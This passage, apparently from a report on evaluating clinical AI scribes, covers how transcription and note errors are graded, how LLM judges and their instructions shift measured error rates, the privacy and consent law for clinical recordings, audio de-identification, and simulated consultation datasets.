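Chance agreement can be high when most errors are harmless. Suppose two graders don't read the transcripts, and each calls a random 90% of errors harmless and the rest harmful. They will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but their kappa will be 0, where 1 is perfect agreement.

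The ophthalmologists agreed 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.54. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement. The ophthalmologists therefore achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance, (0.79 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), which researchers usually call moderate. Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between grades 0 and 2 the same as one between 0 and 1, so a report should also show which grades the graders confused.

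The researchers then compared the agreed grades with the 28 automatic scores for 278 of the pairs, leaving out the 20 that differed only in sounds like "um". They measured association with Kendall's tau, ignoring its sign because some scores rise with quality and others fall. Measured this way, tau is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match. For WER, it was 0.21. WER averaged only about 15 percentage points higher for errors with significant impact than for harmless ones.

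The best score reached 0.42. It came from a small model that tests whether each of two sentences implies the other. This may be why it did better, since "it's painful" doesn't follow from "it's not painful". But a link of 0.42 is still too weak to rely on the score for picking out the dangerous errors.

### A language model as the grader

Having clinicians grade every error in every test is too expensive, so Ellis and colleagues built an LLM judge, a large language model that grades errors in their place. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the true and recognised versions of each exchange and asked it for a grade with reasons. An optimisation program called GEPA repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, using 218 graded pairs to find the judge's mistakes and 30 more to choose between versions of the instructions. The heaviest penalty was for calling a significant error harmless.

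The judge matched the reference label on 90% of the 50 pairs kept for testing (95% confidence interval 82% to 96%), with a kappa of 0.82. The two ophthalmologists' original grades matched the labels 94% and 80% of the time.

The same instructions worked less well with other models. Averaged over five runs, kappa was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.64 for Grok 4 and 0.46 for GPT-5. The comparison favours Gemini because GEPA had tuned the wording on it, and all three models date from 2025. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that a judge will stay accurate with a different model.

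The study can't show how often recognisers make serious errors. The researchers excluded every utterance that the recogniser had transcribed perfectly, and deliberately added GP utterances with a WER of 40% or more. The average WER of the selected pairs was 51%. This was a sensible way to collect errors worth grading, but the share of grade-2 errors among them isn't an estimate of the share a hospital would see. The selection probably also made WER look like a worse guide to clinical impact than it is. A perfect transcript has a WER of zero and no clinical impact, so including perfect transcripts would have strengthened the link between the two.

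Another problem with comparing the judge to the clinicians is that the same two clinicians produced the reference labels. Their scores of 94% and 80% partly measure how often each prevailed when they settled disagreements. The judge learned from labels they had settled, so its 90% shows that it can reproduce their joint opinion, but not that they were right about the risk to patients. Both were eye specialists, although 175 of the 298 pairs came from general practice. Several of the researchers work for Ufonia, which makes Dora.

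A better test would compare the judge with clinicians who had no part in writing the labels, on recordings from other services. Until then, a reasonable use for such a judge is to sort errors for clinicians to review. A clinician could check every error the judge grades 1 or 2, plus a random sample of those it grades as harmless. Someone would still have to make a reference transcript, because the judge needs a record of what the patient actually said for comparison.

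### From transcripts to notes

Word error rate (WER) doesn't work for notes, so reviewers have to find the errors before they can grade them. The audit by Fox and colleagues, published in August 2026, shows how much the result depends on how reviewers look for errors.

An AI model read each of the 565 notes twelve times. Eleven of the readings were each for one kind of failure, and the twelfth was for anything else. The model found 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third model decided when they disagreed. This left 618 findings in 177 of the notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The same mistake often turned up in several readings, so the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors.

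The largest group concerned allergies and medication. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Other notes for telephone consultations described physical examinations that could not have happened.

One scribe that worked from audio replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine. The names sound alike, so the speech recogniser may well have caused the error. The scribe that received written transcripts recorded "Thumb spica applied", although the doctor had proposed that splint and immediately changed to a wrist brace. All 128 findings in its notes must have arisen after transcription, including 53 cases in which the note left out a diagnosis the doctor had stated.

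At least one error remained in 21.3% of the notes from the product that received transcripts, and in 40.4% and 42.3% of the notes from the two that received audio. Speech recognition may explain part of this difference, but the products also use different note formats and probably different language models, and Fox and colleagues decline to rank them. Measuring the effect of speech recognition alone would require running the same scribe twice on each consultation, once with the audio and once with a correct transcript.

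### How one instruction changed the error rate

Fox and colleagues had the stricter of their two reviewing models recheck the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes, changing only the review instruction. They had originally instructed the model to refute a candidate if it could defensibly do so, and to reject it when uncertain. This time they instructed it to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the point corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

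| Reviewer and instruction | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, strict, with a third settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The scribes' notes were the same in every row, so the range from 28% to 97% comes entirely from how they were reviewed. The lenient review kept every error the strict panel had upheld and added 889 more. The two reviews differed most on text under the wrong heading, where the panel upheld 4.3% of candidate errors and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. The lenient standard also narrowed the gap between products, reducing the ratio of the highest to the lowest share of candidate errors upheld from 4.5 to 1.2.

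Neither figure is the true rate, because no outside standard exists to settle which instruction is correct. Two clinicians, one of them an author of the study, checked samples without knowing what the panel had decided. They upheld 32 of the 33 panel findings in the samples. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates in the samples to be genuine errors, which suggests that 31.3% is low by ordinary clinical standards. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items overall, so they may have tended to agree with anything already flagged.

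Clinicians who have to find errors themselves may report far fewer than an automated reviewer does. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. So "reviewed by clinicians" doesn't define a standard unless the report describes what the clinicians looked for and how.

Another disagreement is over whether reasonable medical inferences count as errors. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava, Nema and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to check notes written from 100 consultation transcripts. The average rate of invented content was 35.2% when they told the judge to flag anything not explicitly stated. It fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found, when they told the judge to accept reasonable medical inferences. They also gave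 it a medical knowledge base with the second instruction, so the instruction may not explain the whole fall. The researchers work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software.

They are right that a strict judge penalises good notes, since a doctor who hears about "pain after every meal" may reasonably write "postprandial pain". But their rule also accepts a diagnosis that the doctor never named, if the symptoms suggest it. A British hospital that adopted this rule could score such a diagnosis as correct, even though adding it would make the scribe a medical device.

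Fox and colleagues build evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in results that make evaluation look difficult and necessary, as theirs do. They published their instructions, model versions and findings, so others can repeat the review. But nobody else can check the figures for each product, because they withheld the scribes' names and the text of the notes.

### Why published audits disagree

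Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial scribes with eleven scripts based on real outpatient visits. A researcher played the patient and a medical resident played the doctor. Two residents read each script with each product, which gave 44 draft notes. The residents then checked the drafts for errors, which two reviewers sorted by type.

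Biro and colleagues found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 notes. That's 70% of notes, more than twice the 31.3% in the audit by Fox and colleagues. The types of error differed even more. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's in the Biro study, but only 23% of the findings in the Fox audit.

Part of the explanation is how the reviewers worked. The residents had just read the dialogue aloud, which probably made omissions easier to notice. The AI panel applied a strict standard to suspected omissions. It upheld 6.1% of them, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications, because deciding whether a missing detail belonged in the note requires judgement, while a suspected fabrication can be checked against the transcript. The panel also didn't count a fact as missing if it appeared elsewhere in the note, which was the reason for 10 of the 40 rejected omissions that the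 researchers examined. If the panel had upheld omissions as often as fabrications, omissions would have been its largest category.

Audit results also depend on the product. The same reviewers, using the same standard, found a difference of 29 percentage points between the two scribes that Biro and colleagues tested. The review method therefore can't explain all of the disagreement between audits, but no published audit gives enough information to separate the effect of the method from that of the scribes.

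Even within one study, the choice of denominator changes the impression the results give. A supplier could accurately report the 127 errors as "2.9 errors per note", "70% of notes contain an error" or "69% of errors are omissions". Fox and colleagues found one other study, by Taylor and colleagues, that counted omissions as a share of notes. Omissions appeared in 18% of notes in that study and 15.4% in theirs. The methods were very different, so the similarity may be partly luck, but these figures are much closer than the shares of errors that were omissions.

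### Judges that miss omissions

Omissions also call for caution because LLM judges often miss them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) copied notes that matched their transcripts and introduced one flaw into each copy, either removing a known fact or adding or altering one. They then tested whether eight judge designs scored the flawed copy lower than the original. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The judges succeeded 79% to 94% of the time with added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% with omissions.

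The researchers' explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to check. The judge can look for an invented allergy in the transcript, but a note that leaves out a real one still reads perfectly well. Rewording the instructions and asking the judge several times didn't solve the problem.

Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether each one appeared in the note helped to detect omissions. The most sensitive version still caught only 36.9% of notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact ones. A supplier that relies on an ordinary LLM judge may therefore report very few omissions because the judge misses them.

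A clinician's note isn't a safe standard for scoring an AI note of the same consultation. The same researchers audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. The averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. These counts depend on the review standard, but an AI scribe could still lose marks for correctly recording a fact that the clinician left out.

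### What a reported error rate has to state

An error rate is usable only if a buyer can tell how someone arrived at it. A supplier should therefore state:

- **What it tested.** The errors may be in the transcript, the draft note or the note that the clinician signed. The supplier should say whether the product received audio or text, and give the version and date. Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version number for any of their three products.
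- **How it chose the consultations.** A test that favours difficult recordings, as Ellis and colleagues' did, can't give the rate in ordinary use.
- **What it divided by.** Errors per word, per note and per consultation are different rates. The supplier should give the raw counts and a confidence interval as well as the percentage.
- **What the reviewers looked for.** If nobody looked for omissions, the omission rate is unknown, not zero.
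- **Who or what reviewed the output, and under which instruction.** The supplier should publish the exact wording, along with how often independent reviewers agreed.
- **Which errors it counted as serious.** Fox and colleagues mention a vendor's score of 90.2% for captured information that treated only major or critical gaps as defects, which nobody could tell from the number.

Written definitions of severity help graders agree. In the omission study, two AI models that graded the importance of the same details without a written guide had a kappa of only 0.18. With a guide, kappa rose to 0.66, but the researchers had also changed one of the models and the set of details, so the guide may not explain the whole increase.

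CHAI recommends that hospitals report correctness, completeness and safety separately when they compare AI summaries, and doing the same would help here. A single score can improve because a scribe has stopped inventing dates, even if the scribe still leaves out as many allergies as before.

Here is an example of a usable report, with invented numbers. Two GPs with no connection to the supplier compared 400 consecutive draft notes from version 4.2 with the recordings. They looked for omissions as well as false statements, and counted an error as serious if it would change a prescription, a referral or an allergy entry. They found serious errors in 12 notes, and seven of these errors were omissions. The GPs graded independently, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.7. Because the report defines "serious", a hospital that disagrees with the definition could still interpret the result.

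## Getting real clinical recordings under privacy rules

To measure an error rate that applies to its own patients, a hospital needs recordings of the conversations its scribe will transcribe. Consulting rooms produce hours of speech every day, but privacy and recording laws restrict who may record it and who may listen, and many patients would rather not take part.

### Why audio is harder to share than text

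A hospital can delete names, dates and addresses from written notes before sharing them, but in audio the voice itself can identify the speaker. Speaker-recognition software turns a few seconds of speech into a list of numbers that is similar for two recordings of the same person. Someone with a patient's voicemail greeting or online video could compare it with a clinical recording, even if the hospital has cut out every name.

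People also say names and dates mid-sentence, often untidily. A patient may spell out her surname, or start to give an old address and correct herself. To find these details, the hospital first needs a transcript, usually from a speech recogniser. Recognisers do worst on rare words, including many surnames and street names. If the recogniser writes "Mrs Peake" as "misses peak", a search of the transcript may not find the name, but anyone who listens to the recording will hear it.

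The microphone also picks up other people. A daughter may answer for her father, or a nurse may come in with a question about someone else. Patients also talk about their relatives' illnesses and money troubles. A patient who agrees to share her own medical history can't consent for anyone else in the room. Elsayed warns that background sound can also help identify the people in a recording.

### What counts as identifying under HIPAA

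In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts what hospitals, doctors and insurers may do with information that could identify a patient. It doesn't restrict de-identified information. The federal rule, in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, gives hospitals two ways to de-identify a record, which the health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* calls Safe Harbor and Expert Determination.

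Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most places smaller than a state, telephone and record numbers, ages over 89, and every part of a date except the year. It must also remove these details for the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The hospital must not know of any way the remaining information could identify the patient.

A hospital that released unaltered voices under Safe Harbor would be taking a considerable legal risk. Its list of identifiers includes "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints", and the last item covers any other unique identifying characteristic. The rule doesn't define a voice print. The term usually means the numerical pattern that software extracts from a voice, so a lawyer could argue that an ordinary recording isn't one, although anyone with the recording can extract the pattern.

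Expert Determination is more flexible. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge has to conclude that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the analysis. The rule doesn't put a number on "very small". The expert considers what an anticipated recipient could do with the recording and other reasonably available information, so they might approve altered audio for one university laboratory under contract but reject the same files for public download.

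Researchers who need identifiable recordings normally need each patient's written authorisation or a waiver from a review board.

### Care, research and training under the GDPR

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, treats a recorded consultation as health data because it reveals something about the patient's health. The voice in a stored recording becomes biometric data only after "specific technical processing" that allows or confirms the speaker's unique identification, such as speaker recognition used to find out who the patient is. Software that only separates speaker A from speaker B probably avoids the strictest rules, which cover biometric data used to identify someone uniquely.

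Article 9 of the European Union's regulation bans the use of health data unless an exception applies. Three of the exceptions matter most for recordings:

| Exception | Typical use of the recording | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Providing care or managing health services | Drafting the patient's note | Someone with a duty of professional secrecy is responsible |
| Scientific research | A university study of recognition errors | EU or national law must permit the research and protect patients |
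| Explicit consent | Training a supplier's model | The patient agrees to that specific purpose and can withdraw at any time |

The hospital also needs one of the general legal grounds in Article 6 of the EU's GDPR, such as a public task, so permission to use a recording for care doesn't automatically cover other uses. The GDPR does treat research as compatible with the original purpose if the researchers apply safeguards. Article 89 also requires them to use data that doesn't identify anyone if that is enough for the study. A study of how language models summarise consultations might need only de-identified transcripts, but a test of a speech recogniser needs the audio.

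A supplier that transcribes consultations on a hospital's behalf is a "processor". If it decides to use the recordings to improve its own product, it needs its own legal grounds for this new purpose. It may want to call this work research, but the GDPR doesn't currently define scientific research. The European Commission proposed a definition in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*).

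The definition isn't law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing direct identifiers with a code. In late November, Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* still asked for changes before talks with the European Parliament. Science Europe wants the law to define research by its methods, not by its expected contribution to innovation. Under that definition, a supplier's work wouldn't count as research just because its product was useful.

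Article 8A of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which Parliament added in 2025, also treats research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting data, unless the organisation relied on consent to collect it. A practice that relied on consent to record a visit would therefore have to ask again before using the recording for research, while one that relied on its public duty to provide care might not. But British doctors also have a separate duty of confidentiality, so even the second practice couldn't share its recordings freely.

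### Permission to record

Other laws determine whether anyone may record the conversation. American federal law generally requires the consent of only one participant, who can be the doctor. California, Pennsylvania and several other states require consent from everyone in the conversation, who could include a relative or an interpreter.

Patients have started to sue health-care providers over privacy. Medical Daily's *AI Scribes Are Now Recording Millions of Doctor Visits* (2026) covers a lawsuit that accuses Sharp HealthCare, a California hospital group, of recording patients without consent. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a class action alleging that health-care providers' use of AI breaks Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

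A third case also concerns what happened after the recording. Van Alstin, in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reports a class action alleging that Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio let its scribe vendor, Abridge, take recordings offsite and use them to improve the company's products. Even as allegations, these claims give hospitals a good reason to ask about recording and training separately, because a parent may be happy for a scribe to write up a child's appointment but object to a company keeping a recording of the child's voice.

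Patients often get too little information to make this distinction. Elsayed found that many services tell patients only that recording "assists documentation", without explaining where the audio goes, how long anyone keeps it or whether a vendor trains on it. The problem is more acute in therapy. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports privacy concerns among patients and practitioners.

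Research usually needs ethics approval as well, from an institutional review board in the United States or a research ethics committee in Britain. The reviewers check that the study's likely benefits justify its risks, that people understand what they are agreeing to, and that refusing won't affect their care. Even with this approval, a study needs a legal basis for using the data. A hospital that is only checking its own service may not need ethics approval, but it still has to follow privacy law.

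### Four routes to real recordings

A hospital has four practical ways to obtain real recordings for a test. They range roughly from giving the patient the most control to sharing the audio most widely.

| Route | Main cost | What it permits | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh consent | Staff time to explain, keep records and handle withdrawals | Whatever the patient agreed to, which can include sharing | People who refuse, can't consent, or never get asked because staff are busy |
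| Testing inside the hospital | Secure computers and staff to write reference transcripts | Tests on unaltered audio, with only the results leaving | Patients of hospitals that can't afford such a test |
| Data-use agreement | Lawyers, security checks and audits | Agreed uses by a named outside team | Patients of small services without a legal or research office |
| De-identified release | Editing, expert review and lost detail | Wide reuse, possibly as a public benchmark | People whose voice or illness is too distinctive to disguise |

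**Fresh consent** works best when the form separates care, local testing, outside sharing and commercial training, so that a patient can accept some and refuse others. Staff should ask before the appointment and confirm afterwards, because patients can't know in advance everything they will say. Everyone else in the room needs to agree too. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, so the hospital needs a way to find and delete one person's recording. Some people with dementia and most patients in an emergency can't give valid consent at the time, so relying on fresh consent alone tends to exclude them.

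For **testing inside the hospital**, the supplier installs its software on the hospital's computers, and staff compare the output with reference transcripts and release only the error counts. The GDPR's exception for managing health services may cover this, and American hospitals can usually treat it as quality improvement. Every product gets the same unaltered audio, which makes the comparison fair. However, outsiders can't recheck the results, and some suppliers offer only a cloud service. Hospitals with few recordings could partly make up for this by following one protocol and pooling their counts. Five hospitals with 200 recordings each would have a test of 1,000 without moving any audio.

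**Data-use agreements** let an outside team work with the data under contract. HIPAA has a standard version for a "limited data set", which may keep dates, towns and postcodes that Safe Harbor would remove. The recipient may use the data only for research, public health or health care operations, and must promise to protect it, report any unauthorised use, and not identify or contact anyone in it. But a limited data set must exclude names and voice prints, so an unaltered recording probably doesn't qualify. An American hospital would normally need patients' authorisation or a board's waiver, as well as a contract, to share the raw audio for research.

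A contract also protects patients only if someone checks that the other party complies. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed how the province chose 20 approved scribe vendors. Eleven had submitted no outside security audit or certification, and five had submitted no privacy or threat assessment. The evaluators relied on the vendors' own confirmation that patients' data stayed in Canada.

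**Releasing de-identified recordings** gives the most people access, but nobody can reliably recall a file after strangers have downloaded it. Most public collections avoid this risk by using simulated consultations.

An internal test is usually the best starting point for a hospital choosing a scribe. It measures how well the scribe works with the hospital's own patients and rooms, and it doesn't depend on software to hide anyone's identity. Outsiders could then check the results using a smaller set of recordings with fresh consent.

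### How refusals bias a collection

Patients who agree to recording are unlikely to be typical. The best recent evidence on this in England comes from Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). It commissioned a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026. The poll asked how comfortable people would be with a scribe during conversations about different topics:

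| Topic | Somewhat or very comfortable |
|---|---|
| Routine health check | 48% |
| Sexual health | 29% |
| Mental health | 28% |
| Domestic abuse | 23% |

Suppose a practice has 800 routine checks and 200 mental health consultations, and patients agree to recording in 48% of the routine checks and 28% of the mental health consultations. The practice would record 384 routine checks and 56 mental health consultations. Mental health would make up 20% of its appointments but less than 13% of its recordings.

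This also distorts the error rate. If the scribe makes a serious error in 2% of routine notes and 10% of mental health notes, the true rate for the practice is 3.6%, but the recordings would give about 3.0%. The practice can correct this by weighting each type of consultation by how often it occurs in the practice.

Weighting can't correct for differences between people who agree to be recorded and people who refuse in the same type of consultation. Healthwatch found that disabled people were more likely to be uncomfortable with scribes, while men, Londoners and wealthier people tended to be more comfortable. Some disabled people have speech that recognisers transcribe badly. If these people refuse more often, the scribe will look more accurate than it is, and the practice will have fewer recordings that could reveal the problem.

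Refusal rates could be much lower or higher than the poll suggests. It measured comfort with a scribe during care, not willingness to give researchers a recording, and an uncomfortable patient may still agree. Even so, sensitive conversations will probably be the hardest to collect.

Some patients may also agree to be recorded and then say less. One person who found out afterwards that a GP had used a scribe told Healthwatch, "I certainly would not have shared some of what I did". Even a perfect transcript may therefore misrepresent how patients talk when nobody is recording.

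Better explanations would probably help, since 63% of those polled said they would be more comfortable if they knew how the service would use their data. NHS staff don't currently need opt-in consent to use a scribe for direct care, but 81% of respondents wanted staff to tell them and ask first. Healthwatch also wants clinicians to turn the scribe off for sensitive topics when patients request it. A service that allows this should log each pause, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake the gap for an omission by the software.

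### How to de-identify a recording

Removing identities from audio takes several steps:

1. **Transcribe the recording.** Software records who said each word and when it started and ended.
2. **Find the identifiers.** A language model or other program searches the transcript for names, places, dates and numbers.
3. **Cut or replace them.** The hospital can put silence or a beep over a name, or generate speech with a made-up name in its place. The same person should keep the same false name throughout.
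4. **Change the voices.** Voice-conversion software makes each person sound like someone else while trying to keep the words and timing.
5. **Check the result.** Someone listens for names that the software missed and for clinical details that it damaged.

Cutting a name from a recording is simpler than replacing it, but it leaves an unnatural gap and may clip the next word. Recognisers sometimes invent text during pauses, so a test on recordings with many cuts could produce errors that wouldn't happen in the clinic. Replacing the name keeps the conversation continuous, but the new speech may contain mistakes.

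*AegisVox* (Singh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built and tested at Oracle, which sells health-record software. GPT-5.4 finds the identifiers and chooses the replacements. The system gives each speaker a new voice from a library of 4,062 and converts everything that person says to it. It then generates a new version of each turn that contains an identifier. For this last step, the researchers compared VoiceCraft, which edits existing speech, with F5-TTS, which generates speech from text.

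The researchers used 63.6 hours of public conversations, 390 in total, none involving a real patient. To measure clinical content, they first had GPT-5.4 extract 25,778 facts from transcripts of the original audio, such as "the patient denies a penicillin allergy". They then transcribed the altered recordings and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each fact was still in the new transcripts.

| Result | VoiceCraft | F5-TTS |
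|---|---|---|
| Planned replacement present | 453 of 601 (75.4%) | 535 of 601 (89.0%) |
| Original identifier still present | 21 (3.5%) | 28 (4.7%) |
| Unclear whether the original remained | 92 | 40 |
| Clinical facts preserved | 77.4% | 77.3% |
| Clinical facts contradicted | 391 (1.5%) | 479 (1.9%) |

An edited recording can contain both the false name and the real one. In one example, the speaker gives her name as Doris and the doctor repeats it, but the edit replaced only the first mention, leaving "Nina. So Doris". With F5-TTS, the original identifier remained in at least 4.7% of the edits, and in as many as 11.3% if all the unclear cases are counted. These figures cover only identifiers that the system had found and planned to replace. Nobody had made a complete list of the identifiers in the recordings, so the number it missed is unknown.

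A separate test of detection used 1,051 made-up written queries. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of identifiers it finds with the share of its detections that are correct, was 94.4% for the kinds of identifier its instructions covered and 79.9% for all kinds in the benchmark. Spoken names are probably harder to detect, since the speech recogniser can transcribe them wrongly before the system looks for them.

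### Privacy gained and clinical content lost

The researchers tested whether the new voices hid the speakers by using speaker-recognition software to try to match altered speech with originals from the same recording. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the software is set to miss true matches as often as it accepts false ones. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower rate means the voice is easier to trace. AegisVox's rates were about 37% with either editing program, so the software made many errors but still did better than chance.

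In the edited turns, where the system had replaced a name, F5-TTS had an equal error rate 11.3 percentage points lower than VoiceCraft (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 15.9), so its voices were easier to trace. The average obscured this weakness. The researchers reported whichever reading of the similarity scores favoured the attacker, so these rates are somewhat conservative. But they didn't test an attacker who had trained on converted voices, who might do better.

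Changing the voices also removed a lot of clinical content from the transcripts. When the researchers transcribed the unaltered recordings again, 97.0% of the facts were still there. After voice conversion alone, 77.9% remained, and replacing the identifiers as well barely lowered this further.

Voice conversion did not necessarily destroy a fifth of the clinical content, because a person might still hear a fact that the recogniser missed in an artificial voice, and the AI judge may have made mistakes. A second judge, Qwen3-32B, agreed that F5-TTS made more of the replacements, but it agreed only weakly with GPT-5.4 on clinical facts, with a kappa between 0.25 and 0.34.

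Either explanation is a problem for someone testing a speech recogniser. If a product gets a drug name wrong on altered audio, the tester can't tell whether it would have got the name right in the patient's own voice. Conversion may also remove the accent, hoarseness or slurring that the test needs to include. Choosing a new voice that resembles the old one might keep more of these features, but Singh and colleagues point out that the resemblance also narrows an attacker's search for the original speaker.

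A hospital that wants to release altered recordings could first run the same recogniser on the original and altered versions of a sample. The difference in accuracy would show how far to trust results from the released recordings. A hospital choosing a recogniser to buy should still measure accuracy on the original audio.

### Leaks and early deletion

Recordings can also leak through unapproved software. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes an online meeting on 23 September 2024 in which hospital doctors discussed liver patients. Otter.ai, a transcription tool the hospital hadn't approved, joined and recorded the meeting. It gained access through the personal calendar of a doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023 but still had the invitation.

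The tool then emailed participants a summary and access to the transcript, which included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients. Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the former doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the information, but he didn't respond. More than a year after the meeting, the hospital still had no confirmation of deletion, and the commissioner's office told it to ask the company directly. The office also recommended that hosts approve each participant before a meeting about patients.

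Some scribe vendors delete the audio soon after drafting the note so that the recording cannot be leaked. Elsayed recommends keeping raw audio for as short a time as feasible, and the GDPR bars organisations from keeping identifiable data longer than they need it. But the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, and it can be impossible to check a record's accuracy without the audio. For example, if "clonazepam" appears in the transcript but the patient insists she said "clobazam", only the recording can show which drug she named.

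Patients may not be able to get recordings of their own visits. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes one patient's legal fight for a telehealth recording. The AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge, in one of the first American rulings on the question, compared exam-room audio to a doctor's handwritten notes. The judge decided that the audio served administrative purposes and that patients had no right to it.

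A reasonable compromise is to delete most recordings quickly and keep a small random sample for a fixed period, with patients' knowledge and a proper legal basis. A hospital with 100,000 consultations a year could keep 1% of them for 60 days each. If they averaged 7.6 minutes, as Alberta's emergency sessions did, reviewers would have about 127 hours of audio a year. The hospital should also pause deletion whenever a clinician or patient questions a note. The sample has to be random because reviewers can't use only recordings that people have already complained about to estimate how often the scribe makes errors that nobody notices.

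## Testing on acted and synthetic consultations

Few hospitals can share recordings of their patients, so most published tests of clinical speech recognition use simulated consultations, in which actors or medical students play the patients or software generates the voices. These recordings are legal to share and easy to score. They are probably easier to transcribe than real consultations, though nobody seems to have measured how much easier.

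### The collections most studies use

*PriMock57* (Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues, 2022) describes 57 mock GP consultations that Babylon Health, a telemedicine company, recorded over five days. Seven clinicians took part, and 57 actors played the patients. Each actor studied a card listing a patient's history, symptoms and medicines, and the clinicians aimed for their usual ten minutes. The clinicians used laptops and the actors used mobile phones, in an office with some background noise. The software saved each person's voice on a separate channel.

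Fareez, Parikh and colleagues (2022) published a much larger collection in *A dataset of simulated patient-physician medical interviews*. Canadian medical students and resident doctors recorded the 272 interviews on Microsoft Teams. One person chose a condition and played the patient, while another, who didn't know the diagnosis, took the history. Most of the interviews (214) are about respiratory illness.

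*Aci-bench* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) contains 207 visits that began as marketing demonstrations. A doctor and a volunteer acted out 112 of them, and medical experts wrote the other 95. The published files contain transcripts and notes, so researchers can use them to test the language model that writes a note but not the speech recogniser.

The SIMSAMU dataset comes from training sessions in which French emergency doctors took turns playing caller and dispatcher. Each caller had to adopt one of seven manners, chosen at random, such as angry, frightened or incomprehensible.

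| Collection | Size | Who played the patient or caller | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriMock57 | 57 consultations, about 9 hours | Actors | Laptops and mobile phones, one channel per speaker |
| Fareez | 272 interviews, about 52 hours | Medical students and resident doctors | Microsoft Teams |
| ACI-Bench | 207 visits | Volunteers in 112, nobody in the rest | Text only |
| SIMSAMU | 61 emergency calls, about 3 hours | Trainee emergency doctors | Caller's voice sent by phone and replayed through a speaker |

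Some companies have far more speech than this, all of it from real patients. Chiu, Tripathi and colleagues (2017), in *Speech recognition for medical conversations*, describe early work at Google with about 90,000 conversations, or 14,000 hours. A research organisation had recorded them in clinics with patients' consent. They covered 151 types of visit, and a nurse or relative sometimes joined in. The three public collections with audio together contain less than half a percent as much speech.

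Smaller teams have also collected real speech. *Multimodal system for automated medical documentation and clinical decision support* uses 2,000 Polish consultations totalling about 334 hours. But *MMedFD* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of real Chinese clinical speech, describes public benchmarks of this kind as scarce.

### What acting leaves out

Most of the Fareez interviews are about lung disease, but the people playing the patients were presumably not short of breath. They were also in their twenties, even when they played elderly patients, which Fareez and colleagues warn could affect tests of speech recognition.

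The same team deliberately kept hesitations and repetitions to a minimum, and seems to have removed some from the transcripts. In one published example, the automatic transcript reads "Sure I I have had this cough", but the corrected version has only one "I". If the speaker did say "I" twice, a recogniser that correctly transcribes both is scored as making an error.

The calls in SIMSAMU are at least meant to include distress. But a trainee doctor pretending to be frightened still knows which facts the dispatcher needs, and a real caller whose wife has just collapsed may not know this.

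Acted conversations also tend to involve two people who take turns, each close to a microphone. In Google's clinic recordings, patients were often quieter than doctors and further from the recorder, and one of the two models tended to drop words when people talked over each other. That model got 23.3% of patients' words wrong and 17.4% of doctors'. PriMock57's separate channels remove most of these problems. In their 2024 study of medical terms, Adedeji and colleagues merged the channels to make the test more realistic, which restores the overlaps, but both speakers were still recorded by nearby microphones.

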